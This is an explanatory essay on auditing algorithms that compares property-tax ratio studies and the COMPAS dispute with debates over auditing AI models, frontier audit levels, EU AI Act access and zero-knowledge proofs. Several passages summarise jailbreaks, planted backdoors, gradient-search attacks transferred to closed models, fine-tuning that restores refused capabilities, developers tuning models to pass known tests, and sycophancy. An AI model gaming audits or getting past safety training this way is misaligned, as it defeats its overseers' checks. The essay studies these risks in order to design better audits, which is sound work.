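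The ratios were enough to show who was paying too much and to make the assessor respond, but not to explain the pattern. Lyons told the Chicago Tribune it was as if someone had written the program to discriminate against cheaper homes. He believed the racial bias was unintended and came from bad programming, but he had no way to check.

The Tribune examined the question itself in "The Tax Divide", a 2017 series based on more than 100 million tax records. According to Chicago magazine's summary, Cook County's COD had been around 15 percent before 2009, but in the 2012 reassessment Chicago's eight townships had CODs between 16 and 31. The typical assessment was 10 percent too high in the township covering the Northwest Side and nearly 20 percent too low in the one that includes the wealthy Gold Coast. Excerpts on the political blog Capitol Fax report that the fairness measures were worse after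 appeals than before them in every year from 2009 to 2015, because owners in wealthier neighborhoods appealed far more often and regularly won.

Joseph Berrios, the assessor at the time, replied that the Tribune's analysts were not appraisal professionals, that they had included estate sales and other sales below fair value, and that courts treat ratio studies as open to interpretation. His office added in a statement that private ratio studies were not admissible in Illinois courts (Miller, 2017, *Berrios office responds to “very unfair” article*).

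Estate sales could make fair assessments look regressive if they were most common among cheap homes, because heirs in a hurry may accept a low price, which raises the ratio. But Christopher Berry, a University of Chicago professor, told the county board in July 2017 that five independent studies agreed the assessments were regressive (Lotus, 2017, *Berrios digs in during Cook County Board hearing on property assessments*). ProPublica reported that a sixth study, which the county had commissioned, reached the same conclusion the following February using IAAO's methods.

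The office had a better argument about commercial property. Critics complained that it valued Willis Tower, Chicago's tallest building, at about half its sale price. Tom Shaer, a deputy assessor, answered that the tower had sold for $1.05 billion because the buyer expected higher future income, while the office could consider only current and recent income. The city's school system, which benefits from high valuations, had commissioned an appraisal that valued the tower at $600 million, and the assessor had used the same figure. A ratio study can't settle a dispute like this, because the disagreement is about which reference value to use.

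Commercial property also shows that an outcome audit can fail when auditors can't get the outcomes. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Commercial and Industrial Property Assessments in Chicago* explains that the assessor's office didn't post its market values for commercial buildings online. The Tribune went to court over its request for the records. Once they had the data, Kambhampati and Grotto (2017) added a test that needs no sale prices. They counted the properties whose initial valuation had stayed the same over several reassessments. Market values change, so an unchanged valuation suggests that nobody had revalued the building.

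### What it took insiders to find

One part of the story depended on seeing the code. Before Berrios took office, Berry and a consultant, Robert Weissbourd, had built the county a new valuation model that took better account of location and renovation. In July 2015 the office announced that it had adopted new models. But when Tribune reporter Jason Grotto obtained the working code through a records request and showed it to Berry, Berry recognized the old model. Berry had considered the project a textbook case of reform, and University of Chicago Magazine's *Value judgment* quotes him later calling it "a complete charade". Regressive ratios alone would not have shown that the office was still using the old model, because they could equally have come from a new model that didn't work or from a good model whose results the staff had changed by hand.

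The county's own study went further inside. Its authors signed a non-disclosure agreement and worked alongside the assessor's staff, and an outside expert whom the officials had approved ran the statistics. Civic Consulting Alliance's *Residential Property Assessment in Cook County* (2018) could therefore measure the values from 2014 to 2016 at each stage, beginning with what the model produced before anyone touched it:

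| Stage | COD, county (%) | PRB, county | COD, Chicago (%) | PRB, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 25 | −0.18 | 38 | −0.36 |
| After staff review by hand | 15.1 | −0.11 | 24 | −0.21 |
| After appeals to the assessor | 14.6 | −0.12 | 24 | −0.22 |
| After appeals to the Board of Review | 15.4 | −0.13 | 25 | −0.24 |

The Tribune had already tracked the effect of appeals, but the numbers for the model were new. They were the worst in the table, so Lyons's suspicion of the computer program looks better founded than he could have shown in 1979. The model's input data were also poor. The model used three categories for construction quality, and the county had put 98 percent of homes in one of them.

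Staff review seems to have fixed much of the problem, but part of the improvement was not real. Staff changed 92 percent of the model's values, and they raised the values of 52 percent of sold homes but only 30 percent of unsold ones. This suggests sales chasing, which means moving the values of sold homes toward their sale prices without making similar changes to comparable unsold homes. The office's legal director denied that the office did this.

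An outsider can look for sales chasing by comparing how much sold and unsold homes have changed in value since the last reassessment. That test raised suspicion in 16 of the county's 38 townships at the review stage. When the analysts compared the reviewed values with the model's output, which only insiders could do, the number rose to 23. Access made the test more sensitive, but the outside version would still have given the county 16 townships to investigate.

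Insiders may not see everything either. Berrios's office had given them a sales file that left out every home sold for less than $65,000, though over-assessment does the most harm among the cheapest homes. *Civic Consulting Alliance releases study on 2018 Residential Assessments in Chicago* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2019), released under his successor, disclosed that the file was missing 39 percent of sales in Hyde Park Township.

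### Cook County after 2018

Berrios lost the March 2018 primary to Fritz Kaegi, who hired data scientists, introduced a machine-learning model and began publishing its code along with the county's data. The old approach had grouped Hyde Park, where houses sell for more than $700,000, with neighboring Woodlawn, where most sell for less than $500,000. *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (Farmer, 2023) reports that Kaegi told a panel that finer location data had removed about half of the previous bias. Ratios can show that the bias fell, but not that location was the reason. A skeptic can test that explanation by using the published code to rerun the model without the location data.

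Berry evaluated the results in 2025, using the county's public data and no money from the assessor. *U. of C. study finds Kaegi made property assessments fairer* (Sawyer, 2025) reports that in Berrios's last years, the cheapest 5 percent of homes other than condominiums were valued at 125 percent of their sale prices, and the most expensive 5 percent at 82 percent. Berry found that under Kaegi, the bottom 70 percent of residential properties paid $1.9 billion less in tax than they would have under the old system, and every price group was within 10 percent of its correct share. Both candidates in the 2026 race for assessor acknowledged the study, according to the Civic Federation's *The Future of Property Tax Assessments*. Outsiders and officials in Cook County had sometimes disagreed about the numbers in the past.

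The level of assessment got worse over the same years. Cook County's ordinance sets home assessments at 10 percent of market value, so the ratios must be multiplied by ten to put them on the usual scale. On that scale, the median was 0.88 under Berrios, 0.86 in Kaegi's first term and 0.82 in his second, all below IAAO's minimum of 0.90. A uniform shortfall doesn't disadvantage any homeowner relative to another, but homeowners as a group may gain at the expense of businesses. Berry could only suggest causes, such as assessments being reduced during the pandemic in anticipation of a larger fall in prices than occurred.

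He also found that the Board of Review, which hears appeals after the assessor does, had shifted 3 to 4 percent of the tax base onto homes by lowering commercial values. *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025), from the Cook County Assessor's Office, presents this as the board undermining progress. But Berry hadn't tested commercial values against sales, so his study couldn't show whether the assessor's or the board's were more accurate.

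### Accuracy and fairness across 2,844 counties

Auditors can also use outcome data to check the many assessors who disclose nothing about their methods. Smith and colleagues, including Berry, bought sales and assessment records from a data broker, covering 2,844 of 3,007 US counties between 2018 and 2023. They wanted to know whether accuracy and fairness conflict, as researchers have found in hiring, criminal justice and other areas. If the two conflicted, an oversight agency that pressed a county to reduce its errors might make the county's taxes more regressive.

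They measured inaccuracy as the average percentage gap between assessed value and sale price. They measured fairness with the PRD, the slope of a line, and the Suits index. The line relates the logarithm of a home's ratio to the logarithm of its price, and its slope is negative when assessments are regressive. The Suits index ranks homes by price and compares their cumulative share of assessed value with their cumulative share of market value. On all three measures, counties with more accurate assessments also had fairer ones.

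Measured by the slope, 98 percent of counties were regressive. That figure is probably too high, because the slope ranks homes by sale price alone, which creates the false pattern that the PRB's averaged proxy is meant to cancel. The problem matters less when comparing two models on the same sales, because the same noise in prices affects both.

Accuracy does not guarantee fairness. For two models with the same average error, Smith and colleagues' algebra comes down to this, with values in logarithms:

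gain in fairness ∝ fall in mean squared error + rise in the variance of assessed values

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Better information usually reduces a model's errors and spreads its values further from the local average, so both terms on the right are positive and fairness improves. A conflict can arise only if the values bunch together by more than the errors shrink.

Conflicts between accuracy and fairness were rare. The researchers built two models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three features of a house and the other using everything available. The richer model significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and improved both in 907 of them. They then added public census data on neighborhoods to existing assessments in 1,619 counties without caps on increases. Of the 238 counties where both measures changed significantly, 229 improved on both and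 nine showed a conflict. They caution that conflicts may be more common where assessments are already very good. In the average county, though, an agency can demand better accuracy with little risk of making the tax less fair.

Appeals are the main exception they identify. A successful appeal lowers a value that was too high, and the owners of expensive homes file most often. In Cook County between 2021 and 2023, owners of homes in the top fifth by price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth. Their appeals correct real errors but leave the values of over-assessed cheap homes unchanged. Similarly, from 2014 to 2016, appeals to the assessor brought the county's COD down from 15.1 to 14.6 percent, just inside the limit of 15, while its PRB went from −0.11 to −0.12. An agency that checked only the COD would have seen the county come into compliance but missed that its taxes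 had become slightly more regressive.

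## The case that auditors need access to more than outputs

O'Neil was replying to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. They sorted methods for testing AI systems by the access each needs, and found that many of the most powerful require the weights or the training data. They argue that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss problems that more access could reveal.

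That auditor can query the model, while the resident of the invented county has only her tax roll and list of sales. If queries can't settle a question about a model, an outcome audit usually can't either. The exception is a problem caused by poorly chosen test inputs, which an outcome audit avoids because nobody chooses its inputs.

### Five limits and O'Neil's replies

A language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues say that auditors' guesses tend to miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone planted in the model. O'Neil answered on mathbabe that she doesn't have to guess, because she uses the historical records of real people.

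Her answer works for a valuation model, because next year's houses will be much like this year's. It works less well where a rare failure would be serious. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen conversations with a chatbot and finds no dangerous answers. A chatbot that gives dangerous answers in 0.3 percent of conversations would still pass that check about one time in 20, so the auditor can't confidently rule out a failure rate that high. At a million conversations a day, that rate would produce 3,000 dangerous answers. The records also can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument for any system that people will try to break.

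They also object that an auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may consist of a model and a filter that blocks some of its answers, and an outside auditor can't tell the two apart. O'Neil agrees but doesn't consider this a flaw, because an audit only has to decide whether something is going wrong. That definition of an audit seems right, but one part of a system can hide another's faults. If the filter catches nearly all of the model's dangerous answers, the chatbot may pass its audit, and nobody will know how much depended on the filter until someone gets around it. In Cook County, staff review hid many of the valuation model's errors in the same way.

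Casper and colleagues also warn that tests can mislead, because the results depend on which inputs the auditor picked and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing what is wrong. Using historical records solves the first problem, but a developer can still adjust the model to pass. A system may also pass a test for discrimination while still relying on biased reasoning. O'Neil accepts this as long as the system keeps passing a battery of tests, but biased reasoning is a reason to expect a failure when the cases change.

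O'Neil largely concedes the facts behind the last two limits. Auditors who try to explain a decision by changing the inputs and watching the outputs often get the cause wrong, and the reasons a language model gives for its answer tend not to match how it reached that answer. A developer can also learn little from outputs about how to repair a fault. O'Neil thinks that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and that repairs are somebody else's job.

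She has the better argument about repairs when the remedy doesn't depend on the cause. Equalizing a county's assessment level, for example, requires no knowledge of the model. But fixing poor uniformity requires finding out what the model gets wrong. She is right that the auditor of a whole county doesn't need explanations, but a homeowner contesting a bill needs to know where the number came from.

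### What the extra access is good for

Someone who has a model's weights can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. An auditor can follow the gradient toward an input that makes the model fail, rather than trying inputs more or less at random. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of the time, started with this kind of search. Researchers couldn't see inside either model, so they ran the search on an open model and found that the resulting prompts also worked on the closed ones. An auditor with only query access can therefore get some of the benefits of inside access if a similar open model exists.

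Auditors with inside access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and training on a small number of new examples can make it accessible again. Fine-tuning lets an auditor find out what the model would do if a thief or a customer fine-tuned it, which no record of its past outputs would show.

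Finite testing can prove that a fault exists but not that it's absent. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worried that a model panders to users' politics could collect a thousand conversations in which it didn't, and the next one might still be different. Finding no trace in the model's activations of whether the user was liberal or conservative would be much stronger evidence, because the model would have no information about the user's politics to pander to. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect and that nobody has managed a thorough analysis of a large model. The simpler the model, the more an auditor gains from examining its internals. With a valuation formula, an auditor can read the amount it adds for a second bathroom, which applies even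 to houses that have never sold.

Information about how a system was built can reveal faults without any testing. An auditor who learns that a developer trained a system on the judgments of an unrepresentative group knows which biases to look for. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Anyone auditing Cook County's model could have predicted from the county's crude records of construction quality that it would struggle to tell well-built houses from poorly built ones.

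Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest arrangements that keep the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors could run their tests through a remote interface, or design them on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. They could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts, already standard in financial auditing, would cover what the auditors learn. Cryptographers have also proposed ways to prove facts about a model without showing it to anyone.

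### Access by degrees

By 2026 the debate had moved from whether auditors should have more access to how much they need for a given purpose. In January, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants outside auditors to examine the leading AI companies. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), its founding idea is that companies shouldn't grade their own homework. That month Brundage and dozens of co-authors, including Casper, published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four AI Assurance Levels:

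| Level | Main access | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
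| 3, high | All models, training data and decisions | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion |
| 4, very high | The same, plus checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels describe how much an auditor has to trust the company's own claims. At level 1, the auditor mostly relies on them. At level 4, the evidence should be good enough for two rival governments to rely on, even if the company is trying to cheat. The paper recommends level 1 for every company with a leading model and level 2, soon, for the most advanced of them. It suggested that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if heavy investment began quickly, and it describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

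A county resident's outcome audit would not reach even level 1. But these levels are for companies whose systems might help someone build a weapon, where waiting to see what happens is not acceptable. In a conversation for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discussed AVERI's case for auditing whole organizations instead of single models, since a company can follow good rules for one model and ignore them for another. A cheaper audit makes sense for property tax, because a county can refund a wrong bill.

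Auditors with deep access also still need to check outcomes. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that findings about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models, so the higher levels include continuous monitoring of how systems behave. Most counties issue one set of values a year, so a yearly ratio study can keep up.

### Two models with the same record

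The main limitation of an outcome audit is that it cannot establish cause. Suppose that in the invented county, every house north of the river has two bathrooms and every house south of it has one. Two models both start at $150,000, but one adds $30,000 for a second bathroom and the other adds $30,000 for being north of the river. The two models give the same value for any house in the county, so their median ratio, COD and PRB are identical, and an auditor could not tell them apart with any number of sales.

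If someone south of the river adds a bathroom, the first model raises the value of the house by $30,000, but the second doesn't change it. The difference may also matter legally. If most of the residents north of the river are white, the second model comes close to valuing houses by the race of the neighbors, while the first only counts bathrooms. The resident could find out which model is in use by entering a southern house with two bathrooms if she had query access, or by reading the formula if she had inside access.

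Features in real data are rarely perfectly correlated, but they do tend to be correlated. The stronger the correlation, the harder it is to tell from the outputs which feature the model uses.

### What outsiders could learn about COMPAS

The best-known dispute of this kind is about COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the calculation secret. In 2016 ProPublica journalists compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Their article, *Machine Bias*, reports that shortly before publication Northpointe shared the basics of the formula, which includes education and employment, but not the calculations.

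The journalists found that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were considerably more likely than white ones to have had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were only about half as likely as white ones to have had a low score. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the conclusion of racial bias and argued that the score was equally accurate for both groups and that its predictions meant the same for each. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy a judge but looked very different to people the score had wrongly marked as future criminals.

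Both sides could be right about the numbers. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants, in which 500 of the first group and 300 of the second reoffend. A score labels 600 people in the first group and 250 in the second as higher risk, and 60 percent of the people with that label reoffend in each group, so the label is equally reliable for both. But in the first group, 240 of the 500 people who did not reoffend were wrongly labeled higher risk, or 48 percent, compared with 100 of 700 in the second, or 14 percent. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score will be unequal by at least one such measure. Seeing the formula would not settle which measure matters, because that is a question of values.

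Outcome data were enough to make this part of the argument and to find a mistake in it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) used the published data, without needing the formula, to show that the way the journalists assembled their data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting this hardly changed the two error rates at the center of the story.

The journalists had also used regression to show that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history, which suggested that race or something close to it was affecting the score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested the journalists' causal claim in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* by trying to rebuild part of the formula.

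They started from Northpointe's documentation, which describes the score as a sum of several subscales, such as criminal involvement and substance abuse, with deductions for the defendant's age and age at first arrest. Only the two ages can lower a score. The lowest score at any given age should therefore belong to someone arrested for the first time, with nothing else counting against them, and the lowest scores at successive ages should show the effect of age alone. These scores formed a curve, although according to the documentation they should form a straight line. For the general score, each extra year lowered the raw result by 0.056 up to the age of 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that.

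The journalists' regression had assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the COMPAS score. Race is correlated with age in the Broward data, so if a regression models the effect of age wrongly, part of that effect can appear as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder, first with race and then without. The typical error of their most accurate method was almost the same in both cases, 0.506 with race and 0.520 without. They concluded that, after allowing for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all. They also found that a score based only on age would look as unfair as COMPAS by the journalists' measure.

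But this conclusion is also uncertain. They count 40 questionnaire items in the subscales, of which they could calculate 15. They had none of the 22 items on work, education and drug use, which are the most likely to include a substitute for race. They acknowledge that only the developer could verify their hypotheses.

Even the number of questions COMPAS uses is in dispute. Rudin and colleagues describe it as based on 137 variables. equivant had already told other researchers, in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, that most of the 137 questions are about defendants' needs and do not affect the risk score. The count of 40 supports the company if the software follows its documentation, but the curve for age is a reason to doubt that it does. An auditor with only query access could probably have checked the curve by entering the same defendant at different ages.

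The outcome audit established who bore the errors, and nobody has overturned that finding, but it could not establish why. The reason may matter little to a defendant whom a judge held in jail because of a wrong score. A legislature would need to know it to decide whether to ban the score or just remove some of the questions.

### Finding causes from public data

Outsiders can sometimes identify part of the cause of flawed outputs. The economist Natee Amornsiripanitch built rival valuation models from public data to find out why American property assessments are regressive, and attributed about 30 percent of the regressivity to flawed methods. The reasoning is that if another model can produce fairer values from information assessors could also have used, missing information can't explain that part of the problem.

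This method required no access to any assessor's model, because house features and sale prices are largely public. The answers that defendants in Broward County gave about their jobs and drug use aren't public, so nobody could build a convincing rival to COMPAS in the same way. Even with more data, auditors could use a rival model to measure how much better an assessor could have done, but not to identify which mistake a particular county made. In the county with the river, a fair rival model wouldn't help them determine whether the official one counts bathrooms or neighborhoods.

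### When one person contests a decision

A county can have a median ratio of 1.00 and an excellent COD but still value one house 30 percent too high because a clerk typed the wrong floor area. The owner of that house needs evidence beyond ratio statistics.

Errors of this sort are common enough to matter. If clerks entered 1 percent of answers wrongly, about three out of four 137-question forms would contain at least one mistake, though not always in an answer that affects the score. Rudin and colleagues found several people in the Broward data with long criminal records and the lowest possible score for violence. As they understood the documentation, this should happen only if someone had entered the information wrongly or left it out. Without the formula, they couldn't be certain that these were errors.

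Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a mistake on his COMPAS form, which he noticed only afterward. He could point to the wrong answer, but he couldn't show that it had changed his score, so the decision stood. Rudin and colleagues conclude that people in his position need to see the scoring method as well as their own data. Rerunning the form with the right answer might have given Rodríguez the proof he needed, and the company would have revealed almost nothing. But he would still have had no way to argue that the formula itself was wrong.

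Dutch homeowners have a right to see more than the valuation itself. On August 17, 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a local tax official could at first justify the prices per square meter behind a valuation only by referring to the computer. The court held that when an automated process produces all or part of a decision, and the person affected wants to check it, the authority must make its choices, data and assumptions open to inspection and verification (quoted in Parket bij de Hoge Raad, 2023, the office of the court's independent legal advisers). The court reasoned that the two sides would otherwise not be on an equal footing, because a citizen facing a "black box" can't check how the authority reached its decision.

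The court accepted that an authority can't be expected to add documents to the case file that it can't consult itself, but the authority's duty to make its decision verifiable also covers information that isn't in the file yet. So a town that buys a confidential model would be wise to secure the necessary information in the contract.

The ruling doesn't require anyone to hand over source code, and for most homeowners code would be the wrong thing to ask for, as Dennis Duffy found in Nassau County. The recorded floor area, the sales the model used and the price per square meter would have been more useful.

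The adviser's opinion of November 2023 concerns a tax authority that couldn't support its figures. The authority had valued a school at about €10.2 million and the owner at €7.9 million, because they disagreed about how much the building would be worth at the end of its expected life. The authority took its percentages, such as 25 to 27 percent for the basic structure, from a national manual, but neither the owner nor the adviser could find any evidence for them there. An appeal court had still required the owner to prove them wrong. The adviser recommended overturning that decision, because an owner who disputes a general figure should not have to disprove it before the authority has supported it. He suggested that courts could treat unexplained computer results in the same way, by considering the imbalance between the parties when they assign the burden of proof or weigh the evidence. An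 authority could then keep its model secret, but it would risk losing the case.

### How the EU AI Act orders access

The European Union's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce it, access to high-risk systems in stages. High-risk is a legal category that covers uses such as hiring, education and policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, companies must give these authorities full access to their documentation and to the data they used to train, validate and test a system, as far as the authorities need it for their work. Companies can provide this access remotely if appropriate.

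An authority that requests source code must give reasons and meet two conditions. It must need the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and it must have either exhausted the tests and audits that are possible with the data and documentation or found them insufficient. A duty of confidentiality covers everything it obtains. In its original wording, *Article 21* also lets authorities request the logs that a system generates automatically, if the company controls them. Logs that include the system's decisions would supply half of what an outcome audit needs. The regulator would need another source to learn what later proved true.

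This order fits the property cases, where outsiders usually learned more from records and data than from code. It only partly fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, who would welcome the access to documents and training data but mostly describe methods that need the weights, which Article 74 doesn't mention. A regulator who wanted to fine-tune a model or read its activations would have to rely on a broad reading of the article or on general powers under EU product law.

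Most of the Act, including Article 74, has applied since August 2, 2026. But lawmakers voted in June 2026 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so for now a regulator has nothing to check the source code against. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in areas such as employment, law enforcement and the courts, which would include a score like COMPAS. They will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned, to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Valuing houses for tax does not appear to be on the list of high-risk uses, so a Dutch homeowner would still depend on the 2018 ruling. As of mid-2026, several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that will make these requests, according to the Forum.

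## The case for proving facts about a model without revealing it

Suppose a photographer suspects that a company trained an image model on her pictures. The company won't show anyone its training data, and the model's outputs may never settle the question. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues argue in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) that the company can use cryptography to prove whether it used her pictures while keeping the rest secret.

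The same idea would answer the question that an outcome audit couldn't in the county with the river. The vendor could prove that the model's estimate for a house stays the same when only the side of the river changes. The resident would then know, without seeing the formula, that the model uses the number of bathrooms and not the neighborhood.

In *OATH*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) argue that companies will never accept audits that expose their weights or their customers' data, and that a company whose outputs reveal a bias can pass it off as an overlooked bug. "Never" is too strong, since Cook County publishes its valuation code, but a private vendor has more to lose from disclosure than a county does.

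### Committing to a model

A commitment publicly binds the vendor to one model without revealing it. The vendor combines its model file with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. It keeps the file and the number secret but publishes the string before the audit, much as a county closes its tax roll before a ratio study.

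*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes the two properties that make this work. The string is hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the model, and binding, meaning the vendor can't find a different model that gives the same string. If the vendor changed the amount for a second bathroom by one dollar, the string would be completely different. Without the random number, a competitor with a good idea of the formula could hash each likely version until one matched.

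A commitment is useful even without further cryptography. If a dispute over this year's values reached a court next year, the vendor could give the judge the file and the random number in confidence, and the judge's expert could confirm that they produce the published string. But the string alone doesn't show that the county used that model, because the vendor could commit to one model and run another.

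### Proving a fact about the committed model

A zero-knowledge proof lets the vendor (the prover) convince the resident (the verifier) that a statement about the hidden model is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always convince her, while a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of convincing her of a false statement.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues start by writing the whole computation as a grid of whole numbers, with equations that the numbers must satisfy. For example, to show that *b* is the result of dividing *a* by *c* and rounding to the nearest whole number, the prover needs a remainder *r* that fits this equation:

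2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, which rounds to 3. The equation becomes 39 = 30 + r, so r is 9, which is allowed. A prover who claimed the answer was 4 would need r to be −1, which isn't allowed.

A large model requires a huge number of such equations, and the verifier would have to see the numbers to check each one. The prover instead encodes the grid in polynomials, which are formulas such as x² + 3x + 1, and commits to them. The verifier checks them at a few random points. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so if any step in the grid is false, the check will almost certainly fail. The prover also mixes in random numbers so that the values at those points reveal nothing about the model.

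The proof keeps the model secret, but the model's outputs can still reveal it. If a formula adds one amount per square foot and another per bathroom, anyone who knows the features and assessed values of two houses with different ratios of square feet to bathrooms can work out both amounts. A county that publishes its tax roll may therefore already reveal much of a simple model.

Proofs of this kind could have exposed the Cook County office that announced a new valuation model but kept using the old one. If the office had committed to the new model and then had to prove that this model produced the initial values, it could not have done so.

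### Audits of training data and fairness

In ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send any question that a computer can answer from the data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it's correct.

The cost depends on the question. One audit checked whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular film by estimating the film's rank among the others. An estimate within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, and one within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Checking 1,020 flower photographs for copied images cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 and measured how the recommendations would change if the developer had trained the model differently, which required proving the training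 twice.

The ZkAudit paper notes that $8,456 is less than a thousandth of the average cost of auditing an S&P 500 company's accounts. But the recommender covered only 6,040 users and 3,706 films, so the comparison favors ZkAudit. ZkAudit also reveals the model's general design, and it can't detect manipulation of the training data that happened before the developer committed to it.

FairProof, which Yadav and colleagues built, gives each customer a certificate about the decision made about her. A loan applicant's certificate states how far her other details could change before the decision might depend on a protected characteristic such as sex. This is closer to what a homeowner contesting a bill needs than any countywide statistic. On one set of credit data, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was only 43.5 KB. But the networks had only two hidden layers of two to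 eight units, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large networks.

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH for a company with many customers, and it works in three phases:

1. The company commits to its model and proves that, on data it has chosen, two groups receive favorable decisions at nearly the same rate.
2. Each customer gets a decision as usual and sends the auditor a hash of the request and the answer. This takes about a quarter of a second.
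3. The company proves that the gap between the two rates stayed below a public limit across all its real decisions, without revealing the rates themselves. The auditor then has it prove, for a random sample, that the committed model gave each answer and that the record matches the customer's hash.

The random sample is what makes the audit affordable. If a company cheats so that the gap between the two groups looks smaller by an amount ε, and the auditor checks *n* decisions from each group, then

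chance of escaping ≤ (1 − ε/2)ⁿ

Franzese and colleagues check 3,800 decisions from each group. A company that hid one percentage point of the gap between groups would go undetected about five times in a billion, and one that hid a quarter of a point would go undetected just under 1 percent of the time. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of customers.

For a simple statistical model, the audit phase took about 5,000 seconds on a laptop. At roughly that rate, a vendor could prove all 20,000 values in the invented county in less than four hours. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, or weights, Franzese and colleagues estimate that the audit would take just under 10 seconds for each decision the company has made, but they didn't run that audit.

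The main version of OATH does not check whether decisions were right. A lender could pass by approving the most reliable applicants in one group and the same proportion of the other group at random. Franzese and colleagues also give a version that compares error rates, but the auditor then needs reference values, such as which borrowers repaid.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses no test cases, partly because a model that is fair on one dataset may not be fair to other people. It uses the model's weights and summary statistics, such as census averages for each group, to calculate a limit on how far the groups' rates of favorable decisions can differ, then proves that the limit was calculated correctly. This took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. Because the limit may be larger than the actual difference, a fair model could still get a poor score.

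### Proofs for large language models

In September 2026, *Beyond Training*, a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs as a product, and rated the method as still needing research. Two months later, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves outputs from a model with about 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that without such a proof, a customer can't tell whether a response came from the model the developer named or from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted.

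In the same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system for models with openly available weights. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, an earlier system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed. The tests used different hardware. A token is a word or part of a word.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
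|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 KB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | About 17 seconds | Yes |

FlashProve is fast for its size partly because Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model on a small desktop machine and produced a 93.6 GB proof, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

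Proving a response still costs much more than producing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Few companies would pay that for every response, but an auditor who picked responses at random after they were produced would need only a small number of proofs.

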